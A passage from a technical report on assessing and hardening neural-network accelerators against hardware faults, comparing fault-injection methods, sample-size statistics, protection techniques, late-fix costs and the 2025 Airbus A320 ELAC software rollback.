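| RTL simulation | The detailed circuit description | Every register at every clock cycle | Physical effects, and long workloads because runs are slow |
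| FPGA emulation | A circuit description that engineers can modify and fit on a programmable chip (FPGA) | Answers at close to hardware speed | Faults at points without injection circuitry |
| Particle beam | A working chip and time at a beam facility | Real error rates, including crashes | Usually, where the fault began |

Developers can inject faults in software before they choose a chip. Software injection is also fast. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected 34,934 faults into the intermediate values of a small image classifier in 28 minutes on one GPU.

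RTL simulation is far slower. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete chip with a processor, memories and an 8-by-8 systolic array. One pass through just the first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 took 1 hour and 16 minutes. Engineers can also simulate individual logic gates, one level below RTL, as Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) did in *Safe-NEureka*, but this requires a design that is nearly ready to manufacture.

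An FPGA runs the circuit instead of simulating it. In *Late Breaking Result*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) put a small version of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, on an FPGA and added logic that overrides the output of chosen multipliers. This emulator completed 217 inferences per second, while a software simulator they cite ran 5.8 simulations per second and covered only two layers. By their resource counts, the most flexible injection logic enlarged the design by about 1.7%. The method requires access to the circuit description, so they rejected AMD's ready-made accelerator, whose closed blocks left no way to inject faults into particular computing units.

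A beam disturbs everything in its path at realistic relative rates, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which faults matter. But beam time is scarce. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues calculate in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (2026) that testing each of the 50,000 pictures in a standard test set for one hour would take 5.7 years. Engineers also have to infer the location of a fault from indirect signs. For example, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed silent errors in Google's chip to its logic and on-chip memory because wrong results appeared without an alarm from the error-correcting code.

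Beam tests can also produce too few errors to support a comparison. Memon and colleagues saw no wrong outputs when a narrow beam covered mainly the chip. With no errors, the 95% upper limit on the cross-section is 3 divided by the number of particles per square centimetre, by the same reasoning as for failure-free tests of a trained model. This gave a limit of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The wider beam produced two errors, for an estimated cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Because that estimate is below the narrow beam's upper limit, the results are no evidence that the cross-section was lower under the narrow beam.

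### Circuit detail at a practical speed

ENFOR-SA, a tool built by Tonetto and colleagues, saves time by not simulating most of the chip, which is irrelevant to a fault in one multiplier. The network runs as ordinary software. For each injection, the tool sends one small block of one layer's matrix multiplication to an RTL simulation of the systolic array, flips a bit there, and copies the result back so that the software can finish the inference.

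The tool also needs no injection circuitry. Each register in the array regularly copies its neighbour, so corrupting the source value just before the copy has the same effect as flipping a bit in the register. The ResNet-50 layer that took 1 hour and 16 minutes on the full simulated chip took 5.86 seconds with the tool. Over five array sizes, the average speed-up was 569-fold, and whole campaigns took on average 6% longer than campaigns that flip bits in software.

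Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults across ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights, using 500 faults for each layer and picture. They also examined two control signals inside the array of multipliers. One marks a unit's inputs as valid, and if a fault clears it, the unit skips an addition. The other makes a unit take over the running total of the unit above. A fault that sets this second signal during a calculation corrupts that unit and all those below it in the column, so the top rows are the most critical. Software injection has no variable that corresponds to either signal.

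ENFOR-SA is fast because it leaves out the large memories, the data-transfer circuits and the main controller, so it cannot measure the effects of faults in those parts. It also counts only changes in the predicted class.

Nabil, Saied and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, kept the whole accelerator and simplified the processor instead. They ran NVDLA on a hardware emulator, a large machine that imitates unfinished chips, and replaced the processor with a virtual computer running Linux and Nvidia's own driver. This setup was 10 times as fast as emulating the complete chip and 1,000 times as fast as simulating it. It also lets engineers test software safety checks earlier. Normally they have to wait until the processor, driver and accelerator all work together, near the end of a project.

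Nabil and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on sorting small pictures into ten classes. Single faults in critical signals reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. They also call the 10% a detection rate, which is a different quantity, so the figure is only a rough indication. They consider multiple faults more realistic, but 32 independent faults at once would be extraordinarily unlikely. The result is more informative about faults with a shared cause, such as a voltage dip that disturbs many signals together.

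They measured diagnostic coverage on a simpler circuit, a controller for a serial data link, by holding each of 41 signals at 0 and then at 1. A timer detected 44.0% of the 82 faults, and reading the data back detected 65.0%. The two methods together detected 96.3%, or 79 faults, because the timer caught faults that stopped the controller and the read-back caught faults that corrupted its data.

### How many injections are enough

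A complete campaign on the intermediate values of ResNet8, a very small classifier, takes 9.4 million injections, and one on the larger DeiT-Base takes 232 million. Engineers therefore usually inject a random sample. The usual formula for its size, from work by Leveugle and colleagues in 2009, is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))).

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest. The factor t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Before the campaign, nobody knows p, so engineers assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample. When N is very large, the formula reduces to

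n ≈ t² p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604

for a margin of one percentage point. For the 9.4 million faults in ResNet8 it gives 9,594, so the size of the network hardly matters. (Opinion polls work the same way, which is why a large country needs about as many respondents as a small one.)

The margin of error applies only to the sample as a whole, so engineers who want the same precision for every combination of layer and bit position need a separate sample of this kind for each. An established method that Bires and colleagues used for comparison therefore needed 740,354 injections for ResNet8 at 99% confidence.

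A margin of one percentage point is also of little use when critical faults are rare. In the ENFOR-SA campaign they averaged 0.55%, so a one-point margin would include zero. Engineers can recalculate the margin afterwards using the observed share, which gives about 0.15 points for 0.55% in 9,604 injections. But the formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when a campaign produces only a few critical outcomes. If there are none, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the campaign has proved critical faults do not exist.

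The correct upper limit after 9,604 injections without a critical outcome is about 3/9,604, or 0.03%. On a chip with 100,000 FIT of bit flips, this would allow 31 FIT of critical failures, three times the ASIL D limit for all the hardware together. Getting the upper limit below 10 FIT would take about 30,000 injections without a critical outcome. The same rule applies to coverage. If a safety mechanism caught all of 82 randomly chosen faults, this would support a claim of only about 96% coverage. Claiming 99% would take about 300 detections without a miss.

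A random sample can also miss the most important places. Suppose 20 of a design's 200,000 signals can halt the chip. A campaign of 9,604 random injections has a 38% chance of hitting none of them. The estimated average would still be sound, but the engineers would not learn which signals to protect.

They can improve their chances by injecting more often where they expect trouble. *ISimDL* (2023) does this with importance sampling, which concentrates injections where the effects are likely to be larger. The raw share of critical outcomes then no longer describes the chip. Suppose that 1% of the bits are critical half the time and the other 99% are critical 0.1% of the time. If engineers divide their injections equally between the two groups, about 25% will be critical. Weighting each group by its real size gives

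0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%.

TreeFI, the method of Bires and colleagues, includes this correction. The damage from a bit flip depends on the original number as well as on the bit, so TreeFI divides the values in each layer into ranges where a given flip has a similar numerical effect. It injects more often into ranges that are common or hard to predict, then weights each result by how often the range occurs. On ResNet8, TreeFI needed about 21 times fewer injections than the established method, and its estimates were closer to the results of a complete campaign.

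The NVDLA campaign has no such correction. Its signals were selected by a safety-analysis tool as apparently critical, so the 10% loss applies to those signals and is probably worse than the chip's average. Multiplying that loss by the chip's total fault rate would be a mistake.

### Does a flipped weight represent a faulty circuit?

Most published fault-injection campaigns on neural networks flip bits in software. Bires and colleagues state that they do not test whether this fault model is realistic. The model reasonably represents one real event, a particle strike in a memory that holds weights and has no error correction. Engineers often use it to represent faults across the whole chip, but the evidence is against this use.

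Tonetto and colleagues compared software injection with RTL injection on the same ten networks. Four of them illustrate the range of results.

| Network | Critical share, software injection | Critical share, RTL injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |

Software injection overestimated vulnerability by a factor of 5.3 on average because it ignores masking in the circuit, which occurs, for example, when the chip multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. The ratio varies too much for a fixed correction. Software injection also ranked DeiT-T as the most vulnerable of the ten networks, while RTL injection ranked MobileNetV2 first.

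For permanent faults, flipping bits in a model's weights can instead underestimate vulnerability. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, flipped single bits in the weights of three image classifiers. They then altered the instructions of a real GPU so that one bit in a register or arithmetic unit appeared to be stuck. Flipped weights caused critical corruption in at most 10% of cases, compared with up to 31% for stuck bits. Stuck register bits also caused crashes or hangs in up to 47.5% of cases, mainly by sending the program to an illegal memory address, while flipped weights caused none.

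A stuck bit can corrupt a calculation every time the program uses the register, so some of the difference comes from the type of fault rather than the level of injection. Either way, the choice of injection can affect which protection method looks best. When Esposito and colleagues applied three published software methods for making networks more fault-tolerant, the ranking of the methods changed with the type of injection. The more realistic campaign took about 96 hours on a single workstation and the software campaign took about 3 hours on a cluster, so the times are not directly comparable.

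Injecting memory faults at a carefully measured rate may still not reproduce the failures seen in hardware. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* simulated bit flips at the rate measured for the weight memory in its neutron test. Accuracy mostly declined gradually in the simulation, but two of the six four-hour runs in the neutron beam lost much of their accuracy abruptly. Only about three flips an hour hit bits that the network used, or about a dozen expected per run. The researchers suspect that faults outside the weight memory contributed to the abrupt losses. The network was also learning during all six runs, which may have made some errors worse.

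### Control faults in a deployed network

The most obvious gap in software injection is control logic. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023) reports gate-level injections into the units that organise a GPU's parallel work. Most hangs came from faults in control signals or signals that synchronise units. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) also cites injection studies in which control registers were especially vulnerable.

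*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a network in actual use. The network runs at Belle II, a particle-physics experiment in Japan that produces too much data to store, so electronics select within 4.4 microseconds which collisions to keep. One module uses a graph neural network, which works on related points instead of a grid of pixels. The researchers simulated the complete module and injected 1,442,840 bit flips across its 211,245 signals.

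They looked for three kinds of failure: a deadlock, in which part of the module stops making progress; a run that exceeds its time limit; and an output packet too malformed for the next system to read. Testing every signal with one fault per run would have taken about 488 days, so they injected a flip every 1.8 microseconds on average, far above the natural rate, and let the faults accumulate.

Nearly every run of the full design failed under this many injected flips, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate reliability over years of operation. The relative results are more useful. Across the 5,908 runs of the full design, the network's output stream stopped in 43% of cases and malformed packets appeared in 36%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points by the sample-size formula. A monitor detected a failure after about 24 flips on average, so most individual flips probably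 did no immediate harm.

The measured time to failure depended considerably on where engineers monitored the system. With the module's existing checks, which covered only the network itself and the final output, the average was 110.4 microseconds. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues analysed the same runs with monitors between the processing stages, it fell to 44.1 microseconds. The chip failed equally early in both cases, but a stall takes time to become visible at the output. The first stage to stop producing output does not always contain the fault. In one set of runs with faults only in the last processing stage, the network's output froze first in 33% of cases because the blocked stage had stopped accepting data.

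The study also found that the last processing stage is sensitive to flips but normally receives few of them, because it has under 3% of the signals. When it received only its proportional share of flips, 53% of runs passed, compared with 0.03% when it received flips at the same rate as the full design.

Software injection can miss hangs, whereas this study misses wrong answers. It counts a run as passed if the packet is correctly formed, even when the physics result inside is wrong. It also used random numbers as inputs, because the failures it targeted depend little on the data. Engineers who want to measure both hangs and wrong answers need a realistic workload and a circuit-level fault-injection campaign that records all four outcome classes.

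### Different methods and different pictures

Results from different circuit-level campaigns can also conflict. Ahmadilivani and colleagues used four methods to assess a tensor core, a small unit that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices. They assessed it with both ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers and posits, an alternative number format. The percentages are measured or estimated shares of faults that corrupted the unit's output.

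| Method | Floating point | Posit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic simulation | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Emulation of the gates | 5.3% | 26.5% |
| Simplified cycle-by-cycle model | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| High-level graph of adders and multipliers | 32.7% | 34.0% |

For floating point, the simulation and emulation results differ 16-fold. The stated margins of error are 1.5 to 8 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Ahmadilivani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the number of storage cells in each version of the circuit. This may partly explain the floating-point gap, because the simulated version had nearly twice as many cells. But the posit results differed almost threefold even though both versions had 20,352 cells.

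For an array with 60 FIT of faults, the values of d in this table give a dangerous rate anywhere between 3 and 52 FIT before any safety mechanism is applied. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the chip appears to meet its target. Simulation and emulation agreed that the posit version was more vulnerable, which suggests that a campaign may be more trustworthy for comparing designs than for estimating absolute values. But the rankings in the other experiments show that even comparisons can be wrong, so important results need a check at a second level, preferably with some beam data.

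Vulnerability also depends on which pictures the model processes. In a second experiment, Ahmadilivani and colleagues sorted pictures by the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest scores. They ran two vision transformers on GPUs in a neutron beam, using batches of 32 pictures. Low-confidence pictures had 7.8 times as many critical corruptions as random ones on average. Multiplying the cross-sections by the average neutron dose gives roughly 27 critical corruptions per low-confidence batch and about three per random batch, so the ratio is imprecise. Software injection showed an effect in the same direction, with faults changing the answer in about 51% of cases for low-confidence pictures and 1.5% for high-confidence ones.

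They conclude that random pictures can severely underestimate vulnerability. This is true of the worst case, but for an average failure rate, pictures drawn at random from real use are the right choice if there are enough of them. A batch of 32 may contain hardly any difficult ones. As with the model's own failure probability, engineers should therefore report difficult conditions separately and weight them by their share of driving.

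## Hardening a component and the cost of doing it late

If a fault-injection campaign shows that too many faults become failures, engineers harden the component. Hardening takes extra chip area, energy or time, or reduces accuracy, and these effects are usually larger if the part that needs changing is already finished.

| Technique | What it does | Main cost | Last phase in which it is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
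| Error-correcting memory | Repairs a flipped bit when the chip reads it | 8 extra bits for every 64 | Detailed design |
| Full duplication | Compares two copies of the circuit | About 100% more area | Architecture |
| Full triplication | Takes the majority of three copies | About 200% more area | Architecture |
| Selective protection | Duplicates or strengthens only the sensitive parts | 38% more area in one accelerator | Detailed design |
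| Checksums on matrix products | Compares each product with a separately calculated sum | 1.4% more area and 1.8% more power in one design | Detailed design for a circuit, implementation for software |
| Clipping | Limits values to their normal range | One comparison per value, and possibly some accuracy | Implementation |
| Fault-aware training | Exposes the model to faults while it learns | Longer training, and possibly some accuracy | Implementation, before the final tests |
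| Timing margin | Leaves spare time in each clock tick | Lower speed | Detailed design |

The last column depends on what each method changes. Duplicating a whole circuit affects the chip's size, power supply and wiring, so engineers should plan it with the architecture. Engineers can apply selective protection only once they have a detailed circuit description, because they need it to measure which parts are sensitive. Clipping changes only software, so developers can add it to a chip that already exists.

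### Extra bits and extra copies

An error-correcting code stores r check bits with every k data bits. To repair one flipped bit, the decoder needs a different check pattern for each of the k + r places where the flip could be, and one more for "no error". This requires

2^r ≥ k + r + 1.

Correcting a single flipped bit in a 64-bit word takes seven check bits. Designers usually add an eighth so that the code can also detect two flips, for an overhead of 12.5%. The same protection for a single 8-bit weight takes five check bits, an overhead of 62.5%. The overhead is therefore much smaller in memories that store long words.

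Leaving the large memories unprotected in an aircraft would be reckless. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar-research centre, cites an estimate of around 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a 100-megabyte model without error correction would have about six flipped bits an hour.

Logic circuits need a different approach, which is to duplicate the circuit and compare the outputs. If two copies disagree, the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which, so the chip has to repeat the calculation. A small model that takes 0.3 milliseconds per picture has time for this, since a camera taking 25 pictures a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each. Repeating the calculation corrects a soft error, but a permanent defect will make the copies keep disagreeing. With three copies, a voting circuit can pick the majority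 answer and the chip can carry on. In both designs, the copies run the same model and make the same mistakes, so they protect only against hardware faults.

Software can also keep extra copies of data. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes working on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which stored every critical value three times, once with all its bits inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the program restored it from the others. Storing all the weights of a large model three times would take too much memory, but a program can regularly calculate a checksum over the weights and reload them from protected storage if the checksum has changed. Aviation guidance that Daniels summarises also recommends rewriting configuration registers often and providing a way to reset the application. Such measures suit lasting errors, like the run of wrong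 answers that ended only with a scheduled reload in Memon and colleagues' proton test.

### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Selective protection hardens the blocks where the added area prevents the most failures. Suppose a control block takes up 5% of an accelerator and causes 40% of its silent corruptions, while the multiplier array takes up 60% and causes another 40%. Duplicating either block removes about the same number of failures, but duplicating the array adds twelve times as much area.

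*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, from 2024, applied it to a commercial chip design. The researchers injected more than two million soft errors for each of three networks, two for images and one for speech. They then compared the results with the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip, of which they allowed the accelerator a share equal to its share of the area. For the smallest version this was 12%, or 1.2 FIT. (The paper prints 0.12 FIT, but its later figures fit 1.2.) At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, the accelerator completes 12 million inferences an hour, so the limit becomes

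1.2 × 10⁻⁹ / (1.2 × 10⁷) = 10⁻¹⁶ silent corruptions per inference.

All four sizes of the accelerator met the limits for ASIL B and C, but none met the limit for ASIL D. The most sensitive parts were generally those that direct the flow of data and decode the weights. The researchers duplicated the weight decoder and the unit that manages data going to and from the multipliers. In the multiplier array and the circuit that fetches data from memory, they used hardened flip-flops, which a particle is less likely to flip. With these changes, the accelerator met the ASIL D limit with 38% more area, compared with 100% more for duplicating everything. If the accelerator takes up 12% of the chip, the whole chip grows by about 4.6% instead of 12%.

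Hardened flip-flops alone were not enough, because a particle can also cause a brief glitch in the logic between two flip-flops, and a hardened flip-flop will store any wrong value that reaches it. Comparing two copies of the block catches errors that start in the flip-flops as well as those that start in the logic between them.

The 38% figure leaves out some of the overhead of hardening. The study assumed that the memories already had error correction or a simpler check, did not report the extra power used, and covered only soft errors that silently changed the answer. Permanent defects like those in ByteDance's GPUs need a separate analysis.

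The choice of what to protect also depended on the network. The circuit that fetches data was more vulnerable than the one that processes the multipliers' output when the chip ran one image classifier, but not necessarily when it ran another. A protection scheme based on a few networks might therefore protect the wrong circuits when the chip runs a different network. This is a problem for car makers, who can update the model for years after the chip maker has finalized the circuit. Moving the design from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process lowered the blocks' corruption rates by a factor of 3.3 on average, but glitches in the logic matter more in newer processes, so the best scheme may also depend on the process.

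### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can find errors in a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If Y = WX and e is a column of ones, then

eᵀY = (eᵀW)X.

Adding up each column of the output gives the same result as adding up each column of the weights and multiplying by the input. Take a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and an input of (5, 6). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of the weights are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a flipped bit turns 39 into 47, the outputs add up to 64 instead of 56, and the chip detects the error by comparing the two sums.

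The check needs only one more row of weights. For a layer with 256 output channels, that is 0.4% (1/256) more multiplications, plus the additions. In a circuit built by Li and colleagues, the extra hardware increased the area of an unprotected systolic array by about 1.4% and its power by about 1.8%.

This overhead is far lower than the 38% for the Arm accelerator, but the method covers less. If a control fault feeds the previous picture to both the multiplication and the checksum, the two sums will agree and the fault will go undetected. Steps between the matrix multiplications, such as normalization, need other protection. A sensible design might use checksums for the array, which is large and regular, and duplicate the much smaller control logic.

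Li and colleagues' circuit also lets small errors pass, repeating a calculation only if the size and number of errors would noticeably harm a language model's results. This let them run the chip at a lower voltage, where timing errors are more common, and use 23–24% less energy than earlier methods. The approach suits a chatbot better than a steering system, because an average score on language tasks is a poor measure of the worst single answer. Engineers who used it for lane keeping would need to base the threshold for repeating a calculation on the largest position error the car can tolerate.

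### Hardening in software

Clipping is the simplest change to the model's software. Developers run the model without faults on many pictures and record the largest value each layer produces, say 20. In use, the software replaces anything above 20 with 20 or zero. This limits the huge values that a flipped exponent bit can cause, but it helps less when the model uses 8-bit integers. Clipping can also distort the model's response to an unusual but real scene, which may produce a value of 25. Developers should therefore add clipping before the final tests and leave it on during them.

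In fault-aware training, developers disturb weights or intermediate values while the model learns, so that its outputs depend less on any single number. This makes the model more tolerant of the kind of fault simulated in training, which may not be the kind that occurs in the chip. A team that trains against flipped bits in the weights could therefore spend extra training time and lose accuracy to protect against a fault that its error-correcting memory already prevents.

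Another option, on a device with several accelerators, is to choose which accelerator runs each layer of a network. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, measured how sensitive each layer was to flipped bits, then searched for a division of layers that balanced speed, energy and accuracy under faults. Across five image classifiers, accuracy under faults averaged 9.81 percentage points higher than with a division that ignored faults. Inference took 2.38% longer and used 3.34% more energy, and the method needs no new hardware.

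These numbers are not directly comparable with the 38% increase in area, though they look much better. The Arm study compared estimated failure rates with a safety limit, whereas Debnath and colleagues measured accuracy at fault probabilities they had chosen themselves, using performance profiles of two accelerators. The fault load was probably heavy, because in experiments by Omland and colleagues, one flip in every inference lowered an image classifier's accuracy by only about one point. A load that light would hardly have left ten points to recover. The method also does not cover permanent faults. It is a cheap addition for a team whose chip is already fixed, but it gives no reason to believe that the component meets ASIL D.

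### Margins against ageing

Timing margins make a circuit slower. With the usual allowances of 15% for ageing and 5% for differences between transistors, a circuit that needs one nanosecond is given a clock period of 1.2 nanoseconds, so it runs at 833 MHz instead of 1,000 MHz. The allowance is the same for every transistor, although some are used much more heavily than others.

Li and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how much each transistor will age under the chip's expected workload. For a neural-network benchmark, the highest safe clock speed rose from 868 to 936 MHz, or about 8%. This gain depends on knowing the workload and may disappear when the workload changes, because a new model could exercise paths that the analysis treated as rarely used. Part of the older, more conservative timing margin is therefore worth keeping in a chip that will receive software updates for ten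 years.

Once the chip exists, the simplest way to add timing margin is to lower its clock speed. A 10% reduction lengthens a 30-millisecond inference to about 33 milliseconds, which may be too slow for the steering controller's deadline.

Reordering additions can also reduce timing errors without changing the result. Suppose a multiplier unit adds 3, −4, 5 and −2. Its running total goes 3, −1, 4, 2 and crosses zero twice. In the usual binary format, going from 3 to −1 flips 30 of the 32 bits, and changes like this tend to use the slowest paths in the circuit. In the order 3, 5, −4, −2, the total goes 3, 8, 4, 2 and never changes sign. When Li and colleagues reordered the weights of two image classifiers on this principle, timing errors fell by an average factor of 4.9, or 7.8 if they first grouped output channels with similar patterns of signs. The data can be reordered long after the circuit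 is final, but reordering doesn't eliminate timing errors or guarantee that the remaining ones are harmless.

### Does a late fix cost more?

Engineers commonly believe that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steeply with each phase that passes before they find it. A frequently cited source is *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA study of systems that combine hardware and software. It sets the cost of fixing a requirements error found in the requirements phase at 1, and uses three methods to estimate the relative cost of fixing one found later. *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, by the development-tool maker iSYSTEM, reproduces the results.

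| Phase in which engineers find the error | Spacecraft, from the cost of each phase | Aircraft, from recorded hardware errors | Satellite, from a computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Integration and test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operations | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

For the first column, the researchers derived the cost of a correction from the cost of each phase of a finished project. The second column comes from errors in a 20-year aircraft development project. The third is a calculation for a hypothetical communications satellite, to which a mechanic cannot be sent for repairs. The quoted figure of "up to 1,500 times" comes from this last case. All three methods show that costs rise, but their figures for the operations phase differ by a factor of more than 50.

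The older evidence is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, checked nine sets of figures that the NASA paper cites for software. Only one rested on data from real projects, and four were fictitious examples. Berry (2022), in *Programming During RE*, lists milder figures from a 2016 source, in which the cost rises only from 1 in the requirements phase to 6.7 in testing.

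Menzies and colleagues then studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. For coding mistakes, the time rose from 10 minutes in a code review to 16 in acceptance testing. Nearly all the differences were too small, compared with the variation between individual mistakes, to be statistically significant. The only exception was a threefold rise for planning mistakes that remained until unit testing.

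The counting method strengthens this result because it should have inflated the hours per defect in late phases, yet they barely rose. It divided all the time spent in a review or test phase by the number of defects removed. If a test campaign takes 1,000 hours regardless of how many defects it finds, that works out to 10 hours per defect when it finds 100 and 100 hours per defect when it finds 10, even if every repair is equally easy.

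But the typical project in the study lasted two months and had six people. Many produced banking systems or web portals, and some made medical devices or aviation software, but none made lane keepers. All used the same disciplined development process, which comes from the institute that employed two of the four researchers. The data also stop at delivery, so they leave out any later recalls. Menzies and colleagues mention reports from Toshiba and IBM that, in large projects, a defect found after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as one found early, though neither company published its data. The study is good evidence against a universal law, but its evidence about safety-critical products in service is weak.

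### Why a chip is harder to change than a program

A programmer can correct a line of code and have a new version within minutes, but if engineers find a mistake in a finished chip, they may have to change the circuit, check its timing again and order new masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. The factory then needs weeks or months to make new wafers. Next, the maker carries out part of the qualification, stressing samples with heat, cold and voltage. One common test runs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Engineers also need to update the failure rates and coverage figures in the safety analysis. They can sometimes repair a small mistake by changing only the wiring layers, but they can't add a second weight decoder that way.

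Mistakes in chips tend to cost more the later they are found. A mistake that escapes to a later team is harder to locate and has to go back to the team that made it, and the fix then passes through every handover again. Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, written at Oracle's research laboratory, traces the popular rule that the cost rises tenfold at each stage to software data from the 1970s, when programmers used punch cards. Similar ratios were common in vendors' marketing, but Albin found no public studies behind them. He suggests that companies measure the steps of locating, returning and fixing mistakes in their own projects instead of relying on a general ratio.

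Companies with a stake in the results have also paid for some of the industry's statistics. Albin cites a 2014 survey by Wilson Research Group in which verification made up 57% of chip projects and debugging took 37% of verification engineers' time. Mentor Graphics, which sold verification software, sponsored the survey. The figures describe effort during development and can't be converted into the price of a redesign.

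A company can still make the decision with its own numbers. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make, the company expects to sell two million, and selective protection adds 4.6% to the area and about the same to the cost. Protecting the chip from the start then costs $4.6 million. Suppose also that new masks, prototypes and qualification would cost $20 million. If the company waits and the chip turns out to miss its target, it pays $24.6 million, because it needs the extra area as well. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of missing the target is below

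4.6 / 24.6 ≈ 19%.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the car maker's wait for its chips. Including that delay would lower the threshold. With these figures, a company that is 95% sure of meeting its target would waste money by hardening everything early. An early analysis is valuable because it can justify such confidence.

### The A320 flight-control computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer to another. Daniels reports minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The case shows how a company can fix a suspected radiation problem in thousands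 of products already in use, although these are conventional computers with no trained model in them.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), an alert sent to airlines the same day, traced the vulnerability to ELAC B computers running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same computers were not affected.

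The software remedy was to load the previous version, L103+, into the two computers on each aircraft. Where a computer or aircraft could not accept new software this way, mechanics replaced both computers with two that already held L103+. Neither remedy required anyone to design a more radiation-resistant chip. Airlines had to act before the next flight, and by 1 December fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed modification (Airbus, 2025).

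The direct labour was cheap. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American regulator's version of the order, estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255, for a total of $140,250 across about 550 aircraft in the United States. The regulator had no data on the cost of parts, and the estimate leaves out cancelled flights. Whether this late fix was cheap or expensive therefore depends on whose costs one counts, and the escalation curves have the same weakness.

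The cause is less certain than the remedy. SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was in progress on the day of the incident, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a likelier trigger. It also reports that Airbus settled on radiation as the explanation by ruling out others on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, still described a computer malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too little protection, such as triple copies of critical data, but he says this is a guess.

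If Airbus is right, the same chips were acceptable with one version of the software but not with the next. A software change can remove protection against hardware faults even when the hardware stays the same, so engineers need to repeat at least part of the hardware fault analysis after an update. Airlines could apply the remedy over a weekend only because there was an earlier version that regulators had approved and that fitted the same computer. If the chips had been vulnerable under every version, going back to an earlier one would not have helped.

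### Retraining late

Retraining a model may alter its answers to any picture, so developers need new evidence that the model is safe, and they can't produce that evidence overnight. The change itself can look as easy as changing a program, or easier. Developers can add pictures of the scenes the model got wrong, retrain it overnight and send the new weights to every car without changing the chip.

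Suppose a lane detector is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test pictures, and the retrained version on only 80. Retraining might have fixed 20 errors and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 40. The error rate is the same either way, but the 40 new errors may all be on sharp bends. Comparing the two versions picture by picture takes minutes and should follow every retraining.

Reusing the old test pictures is fair up to a point. Hoeffding's inequality gave 26,393 images for Pai's sign detector, for a margin of 0.012 at 99.9% confidence. If developers compare k versions on the same n images, the limit on the chance of a misleading result for any of them becomes

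2k e^(−2nε²).

For 20 versions, this raises the number of images to about 36,800, an increase of only 39%. The calculation is valid only if developers choose all 20 versions without looking at the results. Usually they look at the results and retrain the model on the images it got wrong. A good score on those images then proves very little, because they have become training data. After several rounds, even the images left out of training have influenced the developers' decisions, so the final version must be tested on a fresh set.

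Old recordings are more useful for retesting some components than others. When pilots are taxiing an aircraft, a sign detector doesn't affect what its camera records next, so developers can replay the recorded flights through a new version. A lane keeper steers the car, so it changes what its camera records. If a new version would have placed the car 30 centimetres further left, the rest of the recording shows the road from the wrong position. Developers can still use the recording to test the detector on each image, but they need a simulator or new driving to test the whole loop.

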